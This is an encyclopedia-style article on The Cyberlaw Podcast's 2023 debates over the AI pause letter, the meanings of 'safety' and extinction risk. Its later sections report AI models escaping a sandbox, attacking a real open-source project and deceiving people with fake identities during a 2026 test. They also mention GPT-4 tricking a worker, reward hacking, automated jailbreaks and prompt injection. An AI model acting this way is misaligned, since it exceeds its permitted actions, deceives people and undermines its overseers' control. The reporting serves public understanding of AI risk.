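# The Cyberlaw Podcast on AI safety, existential risk and the 2023 pause debate

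## The show, its host and the written record

*The Cyberlaw Podcast* was an American audio show about technology, security and law that ran roughly weekly from 2014 to April 2024. The host, the Washington lawyer Stewart Baker, discussed the week's news with a changing panel of lawyers and policy specialists, and often interviewed a guest as well. The show usually covered surveillance, hacking, privacy and antitrust. In 2023 it also took up artificial intelligence, and the panels argued about an open letter whose signers asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, and about a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the government license large models.

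The participants took unusual sides in these arguments. Baker took the extinction warnings seriously, though he opposed nearly every other plan to regulate AI. Mark MacCarthy, a panelist who favored tighter regulation of technology companies, called the warnings a fantasy.

### From a law firm to a weekly show

In *The Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast*, Baker (2014) wrote that the weekly show grew out of his debates about privacy and security law with Michael Vatis and Jason Weinstein, two partners at his firm, Steptoe & Johnson. Both had held senior government posts. By March 2014, after nine episodes, the program had settled into half an hour on the latest legal developments followed by an interview with an official or expert. The first guests included a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence for the United States, and the chairman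 of the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programs.

By 2023 the firm's name was no longer in the title, and the panel changed from week to week. Interviews were less regular, and many were with writers who had new books out.

The notes to each episode appeared on the show's own page and on *Lawfare*, a website on national security law that began carrying the series in March 2014. *Lawfare*'s editor, Wittes (2014), told readers in *The Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast* that the site would have no editorial or production control over the series. Baker also posted the notes on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors and hosted by the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

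In early April 2024, Baker used the notes to episode 499 to announce a break. The Volokh Conspiracy blog published the notes as *Taking AI Existential Risk Seriously*. A week later, with episode 500, he warned in *The Cyberlaw Podcast* that the hiatus might last "for some time and maybe forever." He released one more interview that month, with the cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch. His next episode after that was number 502, released on May 30, 2025, in which he and the law professor Orin Kerr discussed digital searches and the Fourth Amendment. It was still the last episode on Apple's list in August 2026. Baker died unexpectedly on April 30, 2026, at 78, according to Bracy in *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law, dies*.

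### Baker's career and outlook

Baker moved between private practice and government for most of his career. He was general counsel of the NSA from 1992 to 1994, and later general counsel of the commission that investigated the intelligence failures before the invasion of Iraq. From 2005 to 2009 he was the first assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security. The dates come from *A Knowledgeable Insider Warns of the Challenges in Shaping Counterterrorism Policies* (Shenefield, 2010), a law journal review of Baker's memoir.

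One episode from that career shaped much of what Baker later said on air. After leaving the NSA, he argued in print for a "wall" between intelligence agencies and criminal investigators, as extra protection for civil liberties. He later recanted. His memoir, *Skating on Stilts*, blames the wall for crippling the last good chance to find the September 11 hijackers, because government lawyers would not let FBI criminal investigators join the search in August 2001. He also drew the general rule, quoted by Shenefield, that it is foolish to restrain government to prevent "hypothetical civil liberties or privacy abuses."

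The rule is easy to recognize in the 2023 episodes. Baker campaigned for the renewal of section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. In notes collected on the show's page, The Cyberlaw Podcast (2023), he dismissed privacy harms from AI as "still speculative." His impatience with European technology regulation dated partly from his time at Homeland Security, where he had fought European governments over access to airline passenger data. By July 2023 he was suggesting that Brussels's technology policy had helped hold back the whole European economy.

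Baker tended to call it censorship when platforms moderated content by removing or limiting what users posted. When a federal judge barred several agencies from pressing social media companies to suppress speech, he thought the order was justified, but panelists Paul Rosenzweig and Megan Stifel told him it was wrong. Baker was similarly suspicious of chatbots that refuse requests on grounds of taste or politics.

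### The argument of *Skating on Stilts*

The memoir, published in 2010, largely explains the host's sympathy for warnings of an AI catastrophe, which nothing else in this background would suggest.

Baker's argument there starts from exponential growth in technologies that become cheaper and more powerful every year. He compared using them to skating on stilts that keep getting longer, because users gain speed and freedom but a fall does more damage each year. His first example was air travel. Passengers flew 28 billion kilometers in 1950 and three trillion in 2000, and border checks designed for the smaller number had shrunk to thirty-second interviews. The hijackers used a system that everyone else valued. Baker saw wide access itself as the danger, because the tools that enrich ordinary people also reach terrorists, and he argued that governments should act before the first disaster.

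Biotechnology worried Baker most. In a chapter that the Hoover Institution reprinted, he tracked the length of the DNA sequences that laboratories could assemble, measured in base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder. By 2002, a team had built the polio virus, about 7,500 base pairs long, in two years. Four years later, another team had made a virus of 170,000 base pairs, close to the roughly 180,000 in smallpox. Over roughly the same period, the price of synthesis fell from $10 a base pair to about 25 cents. Baker concluded that within ten years any competent biologist with a good laboratory would be able to recreate smallpox, and that the technology would end up in "everybody's hands."

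More than ten years have passed without a smallpox attack. This counts against Baker's claim that the technology would kill people in great numbers unless governments acted, but it does not refute his forecast about capability. His argument is much stronger on whether people could get such a weapon than on whether they would want to use it.

Shenefield reports that Baker thought the most effective protection against engineered disease would be a legal safety standard that biotech companies had to meet before they could get patents. Baker expected business, privacy groups and foreign governments to block it until a disaster happened. His position on AI looks less odd given that he had already accepted controls on a private industry where he saw a threat of mass death.

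Baker was also open about where his fears came from. In *Smallpox in the garage* (2010), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about the book, he wrote that ideology colors everyone's worries about the future: libertarians fear that technology will empower the state, readers on the left fear what business will do with it, and people like himself fear terrorists. In June 2023 he applied the same thinking to AI. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that AI could be used to stop people who misuse it. Baker replied that nobody stops the crimes that encryption makes possible by using more encryption against the criminals.

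The book explains only part of his view, however, because it is about people misusing powerful tools. Many of the AI warnings of 2023 were about a system that escapes human control and does harm with no terrorist involved, and the argument about smallpox does not show that this is likely.

### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk that something, here advanced AI, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm short of that. A smallpox release that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but humanity would almost certainly survive it. Baker did not always distinguish the two. In the notes to episode 499, he wrote of "existential and catastrophic risks from proliferating or runaway AI," which covers both the misuse he had described in 2010 and loss of control, which he had not described then.

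A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it has long since ceased to be. In the debates about Altman's proposal, *licensing* means requiring a developer to get a government permit before training or releasing certain models. The panels also discussed licensing in the ordinary commercial sense, as when the Associated Press sold OpenAI the right to use its archive.

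### The panelists

Most participants were lawyers. In February 2024, after he and Rosenzweig had speculated about how AI models learn to generalize, Baker joked in the show's notes that readers should take "lawyers holding forth on the frontiers of technology" with a grain of salt (The Cyberlaw Podcast, 2024). Ten participants matter for the AI debates.

- **Mark MacCarthy**, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown and the Brookings Institution, wrote *Regulating Digital Industries*, a case for public oversight of technology companies.
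- **Nate Jones**, a former national security lawyer in government, co-founded the consultancy Culper Partners.
- **Paul Rosenzweig**, who runs Red Branch Consulting, had worked under Baker at Homeland Security.
- **Chinmayi (Chinny) Sharma** is a legal scholar at Fordham University who works on technology and security.
- **Sultan Meghji**, a technologist and entrepreneur, was the first chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator.
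- **Gus Hurwitz** teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania and spoke mostly about antitrust and regulatory agencies.
- **Jim Dempsey**, a privacy lawyer, is a former member of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.
- **Chessie Lockhart** joined the panel in June 2023 and made the case against panic over existential threats.
- **Scott Shapiro**, a professor at Yale Law School, wrote *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, a history of hacking.
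- **David Kris**, the other founder of Culper Partners, once led the Justice Department's National Security Division.

### The events of March to July 2023

The dates in The Cyberlaw Podcast's episode list show that the panels usually reacted to news within about a week. The main events were these.

- **March 22:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, publishes the open letter asking for a pause.
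- **Mid-April:** Several governments announce plans to regulate AI.
- **Early May:** News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has left Google and is warning about the technology. The White House holds a meeting on AI risks with company leaders.
- **May 16:** Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee.
- **Late May:** The heads of Microsoft and Google call for regulation.
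- **May 30:** AI researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- **June 21:** Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, announces a plan for bipartisan AI legislation.
- **July 5:** OpenAI announces a research program on controlling AI systems more capable than people.
- **July 21:** Leading AI companies make voluntary safety promises at the White House.

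### The notes as evidence

No transcripts of the 2023 episodes seem to be available. Apart from the audio, the only record of the debates is the show notes, which run to a few paragraphs per episode and are nearly always written in the first person by Baker. A few episodes had a guest host, and the notes to some others refer to Baker in the third person. In most cases, the views attributed here to MacCarthy or Sharma are therefore Baker's account of them. Baker took part in the debates himself, and he wrote the notes to amuse. He titled the episode on Altman's testimony "Sam Altman-Fried Comes to Washington," after the disgraced cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried.

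Baker seems to have summarized the discussions fairly. He regularly recorded that panelists had disagreed with him, and sometimes that they had a point. In July 2023 he asked why false statements by ChatGPT about real people should concern a consumer protection agency. MacCarthy and another panelist answered that libel is a form of deception, and Baker called the answer plausible. A more serious problem than bias is that his notes compress the discussions. In *The Cyberlaw Podcast* notes for May 9, 2023, Baker (2023) wrote that MacCarthy had called existential risks a fantasy and that a debate then broke out among MacCarthy, Jones and himself. He gave no reasons for MacCarthy's view and did not report what Jones argued, so a reader cannot tell which side Jones took.

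The wording also varies from site to site. In the version of those notes on *Lawfare* and on the show's own page, Baker wrote that existential risks are "a bigger concern." The version at *Reason*, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *How worried should we be about "existential" AI risk?*, has "a real concern." "Bigger" leaves the comparison unspecified and could mean that he ranked extinction above the other problems of AI, while "real" means only that the risks are not a fantasy. There is no way to tell which word he preferred or why it changed, so it is safer to credit him with the weaker claim.

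The sites also carry slightly different sets of episodes. Lawfare's *Latest in Cyberlaw Podcast*, an index of the series, has no entry for the episodes of April 4 and April 11, 2023, the second of which was titled "What Makes AI Safe?" It also skips from the May 16 episode to the May 31 episode, omitting the one on Altman's testimony. Two of these three missing episodes are among those that bear most directly on AI.

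## The pause letter and the dispute over what "safety" means

The open letter reached the news about a week after its official date. When Fortune (2023) covered it on March 29, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By May 5 the total was 27,565. Answering critics in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that its staff wrote the letter after consulting outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signers had no part in drafting it.

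### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would apply only to training at that scale, so companies could keep selling their existing models and most AI research could continue. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors." If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

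Critics immediately pointed out that "more powerful than GPT-4" is not a measurement. The institute answered that the amount of computation used to train a model is a good proxy for its power, so a pause could cover every training run above some threshold, which it did not specify.

The signers also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write a common set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts auditing compliance. Any system built under the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt," the American standard for a criminal conviction. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers create new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, settle who is liable for harm, and pay for safety research. The institute conceded in its answers that this program would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months."

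To argue for an immediate pause, the signers quoted OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power. The signers said that point had arrived.

### One sentence on April 4

The show responded only briefly. The April 4 episode, with panelists Dmitri Alperovitch and Winnona DeSombre Berners, was mostly about computer chips, spyware and TikTok. Baker (2023), in *Letting the Chips Fall*, discussed the letter at the end of an item on Italy, where the data protection regulator had just forced ChatGPT out of the country. He allowed that the pace of AI might be a safety concern, but he found the letter "hardly persuasive," especially in a world where "safety" seemed to be mostly about "stamping out bad pronouns."

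Baker did not discuss the length of the pause, the GPT-4 threshold or the moratorium. He reported that Alperovitch shared his surprise at Italy's decision, but did not say whether Alperovitch agreed with him about the letter. He reported no view from DeSombre Berners on either subject. It would be a mistake to treat this aside as the program's considered verdict.

The complaint behind it was a regular one, though, and predated news of the letter. A week earlier, on March 28, Jim Dempsey had reviewed the latest chatbots, including Google's Bard, which made up facts much as OpenAI's models did. He and Baker then argued about press reports of chatbots giving objectionable answers. In his notes to *China in the Bull Shop* (2023), Baker called the fascination with such stories "wacky and unjustified" and said they served to justify imposing left-wing values on AI output. He added that the output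 already scored as left-leaning or libertarian on 14 of 15 standard tests of ideology. The notes omit Dempsey's side of the argument. The test scores are some evidence of a lean, but they don't show whether someone put it there on purpose or the models absorbed it from their training text.

On April 11 the show discussed AI safety at greater length. Jeffery Atik explained attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh how parts of a text relate to each other, and then reviewed safety reports from OpenAI and Stanford. Baker (2023) wrote in *What Makes AI Safe?* that what AI safety covers "remains opaque." He also found the term toxic because of what he called ideological purges by Silicon Valley's "trust and safety" departments, which police content and user conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What makes AI safe?* called these departments "content suppression bureaucracies."

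Yet in both versions Baker also had "no doubt" that the most ambitious AI work raised a potential existential issue. This goes well beyond what he had conceded a week earlier and is close to the letter's premise. He seems to have accepted the danger but distrusted the people who offered to deal with it.

### The complaint in December

Baker kept collecting examples. In mid-April he mocked Microsoft because asking its image generator for Taiwan's flag violated the terms of service. He noted on The Cyberlaw Podcast's page that asking for China's flag was also a violation, but asking for the American or German flag was not. In early December, Microsoft's software refused to draw rubble bouncing around a courthouse until he said a gas explosion had caused it.

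Megan Stifel opened the December 12 episode by surveying recent AI failures. The AI company Anthropic had found that its model discriminated by race, gender and age, and that telling it to "really, really, really" avoid doing so sharply reduced the problem. Baker read Anthropic's paper as showing that the severe bias was against older white men, as was the bias that remained after the instruction. Other researchers had made jailbreaking, or getting around an AI model's restrictions, 25 times faster by using another model to do it. Baker thought this was good news for people who hate AI's "ham-handed political correctness."

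The show's page again differs in wording from The Volokh Conspiracy. It refers to failures of "AI trust and safety," while Baker's *Adventures in AI alignment* (2023) refers to failures of AI "alignment." Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, which is the main subject of the work on extinction risk that Baker took seriously. By using the two terms interchangeably, he treated a content policy and a research problem as the same thing.

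### Two meanings of safety

Much of the quarrel comes from switching between two meanings of "safety." It can mean controlling dangerous systems, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks, or act against the instructions of the people running it. It can also mean controlling offensive output, such as slurs, stereotypes or political opinions that a company does not want its chatbot to express. Baker's complaints in the spring of 2023 were nearly all about offensive output.

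The letter's signers wrote mostly about dangerous systems. They described a race to build systems that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control," and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. As their standard of safety, they cited an international principle that AI should "function appropriately" and not pose unreasonable safety risks, which is how engineers talk about a product. The signers also had some concerns about content. They asked whether machines should flood the public with "propaganda and untruth," and they wanted watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic. But these concerns were about the volume and source of falsehood, and the letter does not mention pronouns or propose restricting what a chatbot may say on a political subject.

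Baker's remark therefore does not affect the case for a pause. Even if every trust and safety department in California were as biased as he believed, it would still be an open question whether a system much stronger than GPT-4 could be controlled. Removing all of a company's content rules would not make its next model easier to predict. The institute's own examples concerned weapons and deception, not manners. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model meant to design medicines could generate new chemical weapons instead, and OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep machines out.

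The December stories support the signers' case. If a developer has to plead with its model not to discriminate, and another model can quickly get it to bypass its restrictions, then developers do not have firm control of what they build. Jailbreaking also isn't confined to political restrictions. A technique that gets a chatbot to tell a forbidden joke may well get it to explain how to make a pathogen, and engineered disease had been Baker's greatest worry since 2010.

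Part of his worry still holds, although he did not spell it out in these notes. The signers wanted "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI," and did not confine them to dangerous capabilities. They listed "safe" beside "trustworthy" and "loyal" among the qualities they wanted in today's systems. In its answers to critics, the institute counts discrimination, bias and misinformation among the harms that deserve attention, and mentions its support for rules against them. An agency able to hold up a model until it is safe would face pressure to treat offensive answers as a safety defect, and a company waiting for approval would have good reason to agree. The same staff, using the same training methods, could end up handling both dangerous capabilities and offensive answers.

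Baker got a better example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini model drew historical figures with invented racial diversity. In *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley*, Baker (2024) argued that these images were no accident. The case makes it more plausible that a developer will build social preferences into a model. But Google did this without a regulator, so the case is little evidence of what a regulator would add.

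The worry about censorship is a reason to define an AI agency's powers narrowly, for instance by limiting it to testing models for weapons and hacking skills. It is a much weaker argument against the pause, because halting all training runs above a fixed amount of computation requires no judgment about a model's output and so offers little opportunity for censorship.

### Stronger objections from outside the show

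Better arguments against the letter were in circulation that spring, but none of the ones below come from Baker's notes.

The pause would have been hard to enforce. The signers wanted it to be verifiable but did not say who would verify it, and any laboratory that cheated would gain on those that complied. The institute believed that the companies wanted to pause but felt unable to while competitors went on, and that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure. This may be right about the companies, but it does not explain how to get the commitment. The institute's precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted some genetic engineering experiments agreed on rules for resuming them, but most of those scientists worked at universities and had no product on sale.

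Critics also asked whether a pause would let other countries, in practice China, catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first point is reasonable if the pause really ends after six months, but it is hard to reconcile with the admission that the governance work would take longer. At the end of September the laboratories would have either resumed with that work unfinished or extended the pause, and each extension would have made the concern about China harder to dismiss.

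Other criticism concerned the people behind the letter. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, a newsletter column supporting the pause, noted that some of the supposed signers had never signed, and that the institute's main funder was Musk, who had AI ambitions. The linguist Emily Bender called the letter a "hot mess" and argued that talk of doom flatters AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. These points are a good reason to read the letter with suspicion, but like Baker's remark about pronouns, they do not bear on whether the systems can be controlled.

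Perhaps the most damaging objection came from Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies the signers had asked to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to much effect, so research on them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. Amodei had a commercial interest in the question. His objection is also stronger against the program's technical half than against its policy half, since governments could have begun setting up audits and liability rules without a dangerous model to study.

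### What happened afterwards

No laboratory paused in 2023, and no government imposed a moratorium. By December Google had released Gemini to compete with OpenAI's models.

Three years later, several companies slowed down for reasons related to control. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On September 12, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research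 on improving later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay amounts to at least six weeks at one company, while the pause letter's signers had wanted six months at every laboratory. Also on November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI's abilities should exceed those of people.

The companies still reject a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," in part because authoritarian states might then build it first. In September he had written that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than that lead provides, so AI research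 and development should pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause by law. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools a deliberate slowdown would need. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspects the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors, and has dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

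## Is extinction a real concern or a distraction?

Baker had dismissed the pause letter in a sentence, but five weeks later the fear behind it led to an argument on the show after Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Hinton, whom the press called the "godfather of AI," resigned to speak more freely about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). On May 9, 2023, MacCarthy called such risks a fantasy, and he, Baker and Nate Jones argued about it.

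The panel agreed more readily about that week's White House meeting on AI risks. Baker wrote in the notes that the meeting seemed to follow MacCarthy's prescription of "let's worry about tomorrow tomorrow," which hints at what MacCarthy meant. Leaving a problem for tomorrow implies that it may well arrive, which is different from calling it a fantasy. MacCarthy may have held both views, or Baker may have made one of them starker for effect.

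### The June 6 debate

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that AI is an extinction level threat*. The statement included no probability, date or policy.

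A week later MacCarthy called the researchers' appeal, in Baker's paraphrase, a "sci-fi distraction" from the issues that really needed regulation. He named copyright, privacy, fraud and competition. His Brookings profile, *Mark MacCarthy*, lists privacy and competition policy among his research fields.

Baker said he was "utterly flummoxed" that people on the left thought extinction was not worth discussing until lawmakers had dealt with more immediate proposals. He also doubted that the issues on MacCarthy's list required new laws about AI. He pointed out that copyright owners were already suing and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was ready to pursue fraud and monopolization. He thought the privacy harms were speculative.

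Baker's view soon gained some support. By mid-July the FTC was investigating OpenAI, and MacCarthy himself argued on the show that the agency was reusing the tactic that had made it the country's de facto privacy regulator. That is close to Baker's point that existing law could stretch to cover AI. But Baker was relying on an agency he regularly accused of pushing the law too far, and the FTC's eagerness to sue didn't guarantee that existing law would work. In the same July episode, the panel discussed how the FTC had failed to persuade the courts to suspend Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard.

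Baker's treatment of privacy is harder to defend. If being "speculative" is a reason to leave a harm alone, it applies even more to extinction, which nobody has ever observed. Baker could have answered that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention because it would be so much worse. He did not make that argument in the notes, and it would not justify ignoring privacy.

Paul Rosenzweig added that the panel was repeating a debate that was happening privately in the Biden administration. If he was right, people in a Democratic administration also disagreed about extinction, so Baker's complaint about "the left" was too broad.

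Baker and MacCarthy were also partly addressing different questions. Baker was defending discussion of extinction risk, which takes few resources, while MacCarthy was talking about which problems need regulation, which takes staff, money and votes. MacCarthy combined three claims that call for different evidence: that the danger is not real, that it is too far off to act on now, and that talking about it takes attention from harms already happening.

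### Whether the danger is real

Some critics denied the danger outright. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the warnings to earlier ones about the population bomb, peak oil and other catastrophes that never came. Those failures are a good reason to distrust people who confidently predict catastrophe, but they are little evidence about any particular danger. Any record of extinction predictions would contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

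Expert opinion also counts against dismissing extinction as a "fantasy." In a 2022 survey that Jacobin cited, nearly half of the machine learning researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because skill at building these systems does not make anyone good at forecasting their effects, but it is better evidence that the worry was common among people who knew the technology.

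MacCarthy does not seem to have published an essay on existential risk in 2023. The nearest thing to a written case for his position is *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, his own think tank. It describes AI models as tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, but concedes that a tool can carry out an instruction in ways its makers never wanted. In one example, developers trained a program to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win, but it drove in circles collecting points and never finished. The commentary says a mistake of this kind could be disastrous with a system far more capable than people, because almost any goal gives the system a reason to gather resources and avoid being turned off. It calls building such systems before solving the problem "extremely risky."

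Baker blurred the difference between misalignment and malice in July 2023, when he described a "misaligned" superintelligence as "in other words evil." The racing program was misaligned because its goal was badly specified, not because it was malicious.

A test in July 2026 gave much better evidence about control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. AISI reported that on July 28, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then found that the model had proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source project and stopped the tests.

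Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the cybertesting exercise in nine of 43 runs. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol together, and knew of no real-world harm. The actions included creating fake online identities to deceive people.

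At first the testers could not tell whether the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the warning did not lower the rate of attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) that Anthropic considered the behavior severe.

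Such conduct seems to have been rare. Anthropic searched a large body of other test records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found four incidents, all of which it already knew about. In those cases, the testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

The July test is strong evidence against the idea that a model does only what people tell it to do, because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack an outside project. But the model was running without its usual safeguards and pursuing a small goal that people had set, and staff were able to stop it. To threaten humanity, a system would also need a way to kill on an enormous scale and the ability to keep people from shutting it down, neither of which the test measured.

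Misuse requires only a capable tool and a person who wants to do harm, not such a chain of events, so "sci-fi" was never a good description of that danger. Baker was more convincing on this risk. On June 13, 2023, he described an essay by Marc Andreessen against AI regulation as "pretty persuasive until the end," and objected only to its answer on criminals who use AI.

### Whether it is too far off

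Many people who accepted the danger in principle put it in the distant future. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argues that if the statement's signers believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything to governments. It adds that if they believed, as seemed more likely, that runaway AI needed a scientific advance nobody could anticipate, then it was less pressing than war or pandemics.

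The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the danger is some years away and preparing for it will also take years. An advance that nobody can anticipate might also come soon, so uncertainty about the date is a poor reason to assume the danger is far off.

The show's own reasons for doubt were more technical. On June 28, Chessie Lockhart argued against panicking over existential threats, which *MIT Technology Review* had covered that week. Baker did not record her arguments. Someone can advise against panic and still think the risk is real.

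On July 11, Sultan Meghji played down OpenAI's claim to have taken a step toward preventing a misaligned superintelligence. He had a point, because OpenAI had announced a research team, not a result. According to the Center for AI Safety, the team's goal was to align superintelligence, and OpenAI gave it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Meghji also suggested that progress might stall as companies trained new models on internet text written by older ones. Such training can plausibly degrade a model, but it did not stop the field from advancing.

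Baker and Scott Shapiro questioned the danger of AI on October 31, just after Hinton and other prominent researchers had urged AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and to accept liability for serious harm. In the notes on The Cyberlaw Podcast's page, Baker wrote that the two of them puzzled over how dangerous AI could be when even the most advanced systems got multiplication right only 85 percent of the time.

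The inference was weak even then. Language models learn to predict text, and their abilities are uneven, so a model that fails at long multiplication may still write working code or a convincing fraudulent email. Safety depends on the most dangerous thing a system can do. Shapiro had explained part of this himself in September, when he described how hidden instructions in a document could take over a model. Such attacks don't depend on how well the model does arithmetic, and he noted that they could have real-world consequences because companies were connecting models to email, spreadsheets and cars.

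AI has since become good at mathematics, so its weakness there is no longer a reason to think it safe. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This ability does not necessarily make a system dangerous.

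The Brookings commentary of July 2025 offered more evidence for the argument that the danger is far off. Training ever larger models seemed to be bringing smaller gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only a modest improvement and still made up answers about 37 percent of the time on one measure. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time.

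That conclusion soon looked outdated. By November 2026, Anthropic had adopted a waiting period before using each new frontier model in research on later ones, a rule that makes sense only if the models do useful research. The survey may still be right about what general intelligence requires. But Brookings also accepted that safety measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence, so by its own reasoning the case for acting is much stronger now than in 2025.

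Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, had warned against relying on such limits, arguing that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations and that many risks which have not appeared yet could appear quickly. "Let's worry about tomorrow tomorrow" is sensible when a problem gives plenty of warning and a response is quick to organize, but legislatures and regulators are seldom quick. Still, Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 applies here too, and MacCarthy's advice was better in 2023 than it looks now.

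### Whether it crowds out present harms

Talk of extinction could be a distraction even if the danger were real and near. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that focusing on extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does to society today. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, treating extinction talk as ideological because it draws the public and regulators away from the concentration of economic and computing power in a few hands.

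Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied that people can take doomsday risks seriously and talk about present harms too. They are plainly right, but it is still unclear whether attention to doomsday risks displaces attention to present harms in practice. To show that it does, a critic would need evidence such as a privacy bill that failed because legislators were focused on extinction risk. Baker's notes include no such example from MacCarthy.

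The podcast itself is a small piece of evidence against MacCarthy's view. After Meghji covered superintelligence on July 11, he and Baker discussed faked voices, New York City's law on AI in hiring, and copyright claims against AI companies. Extinction was a small part of the show's AI coverage in 2023, and most of the rest was about present-day disputes of the kind MacCarthy cared about.

Warnings of catastrophe may even have helped. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* recommended starting with existential risk, partly because it had caught the attention of policymakers in both parties. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, however, governments moved away from existential risk, according to the Brookings commentary.

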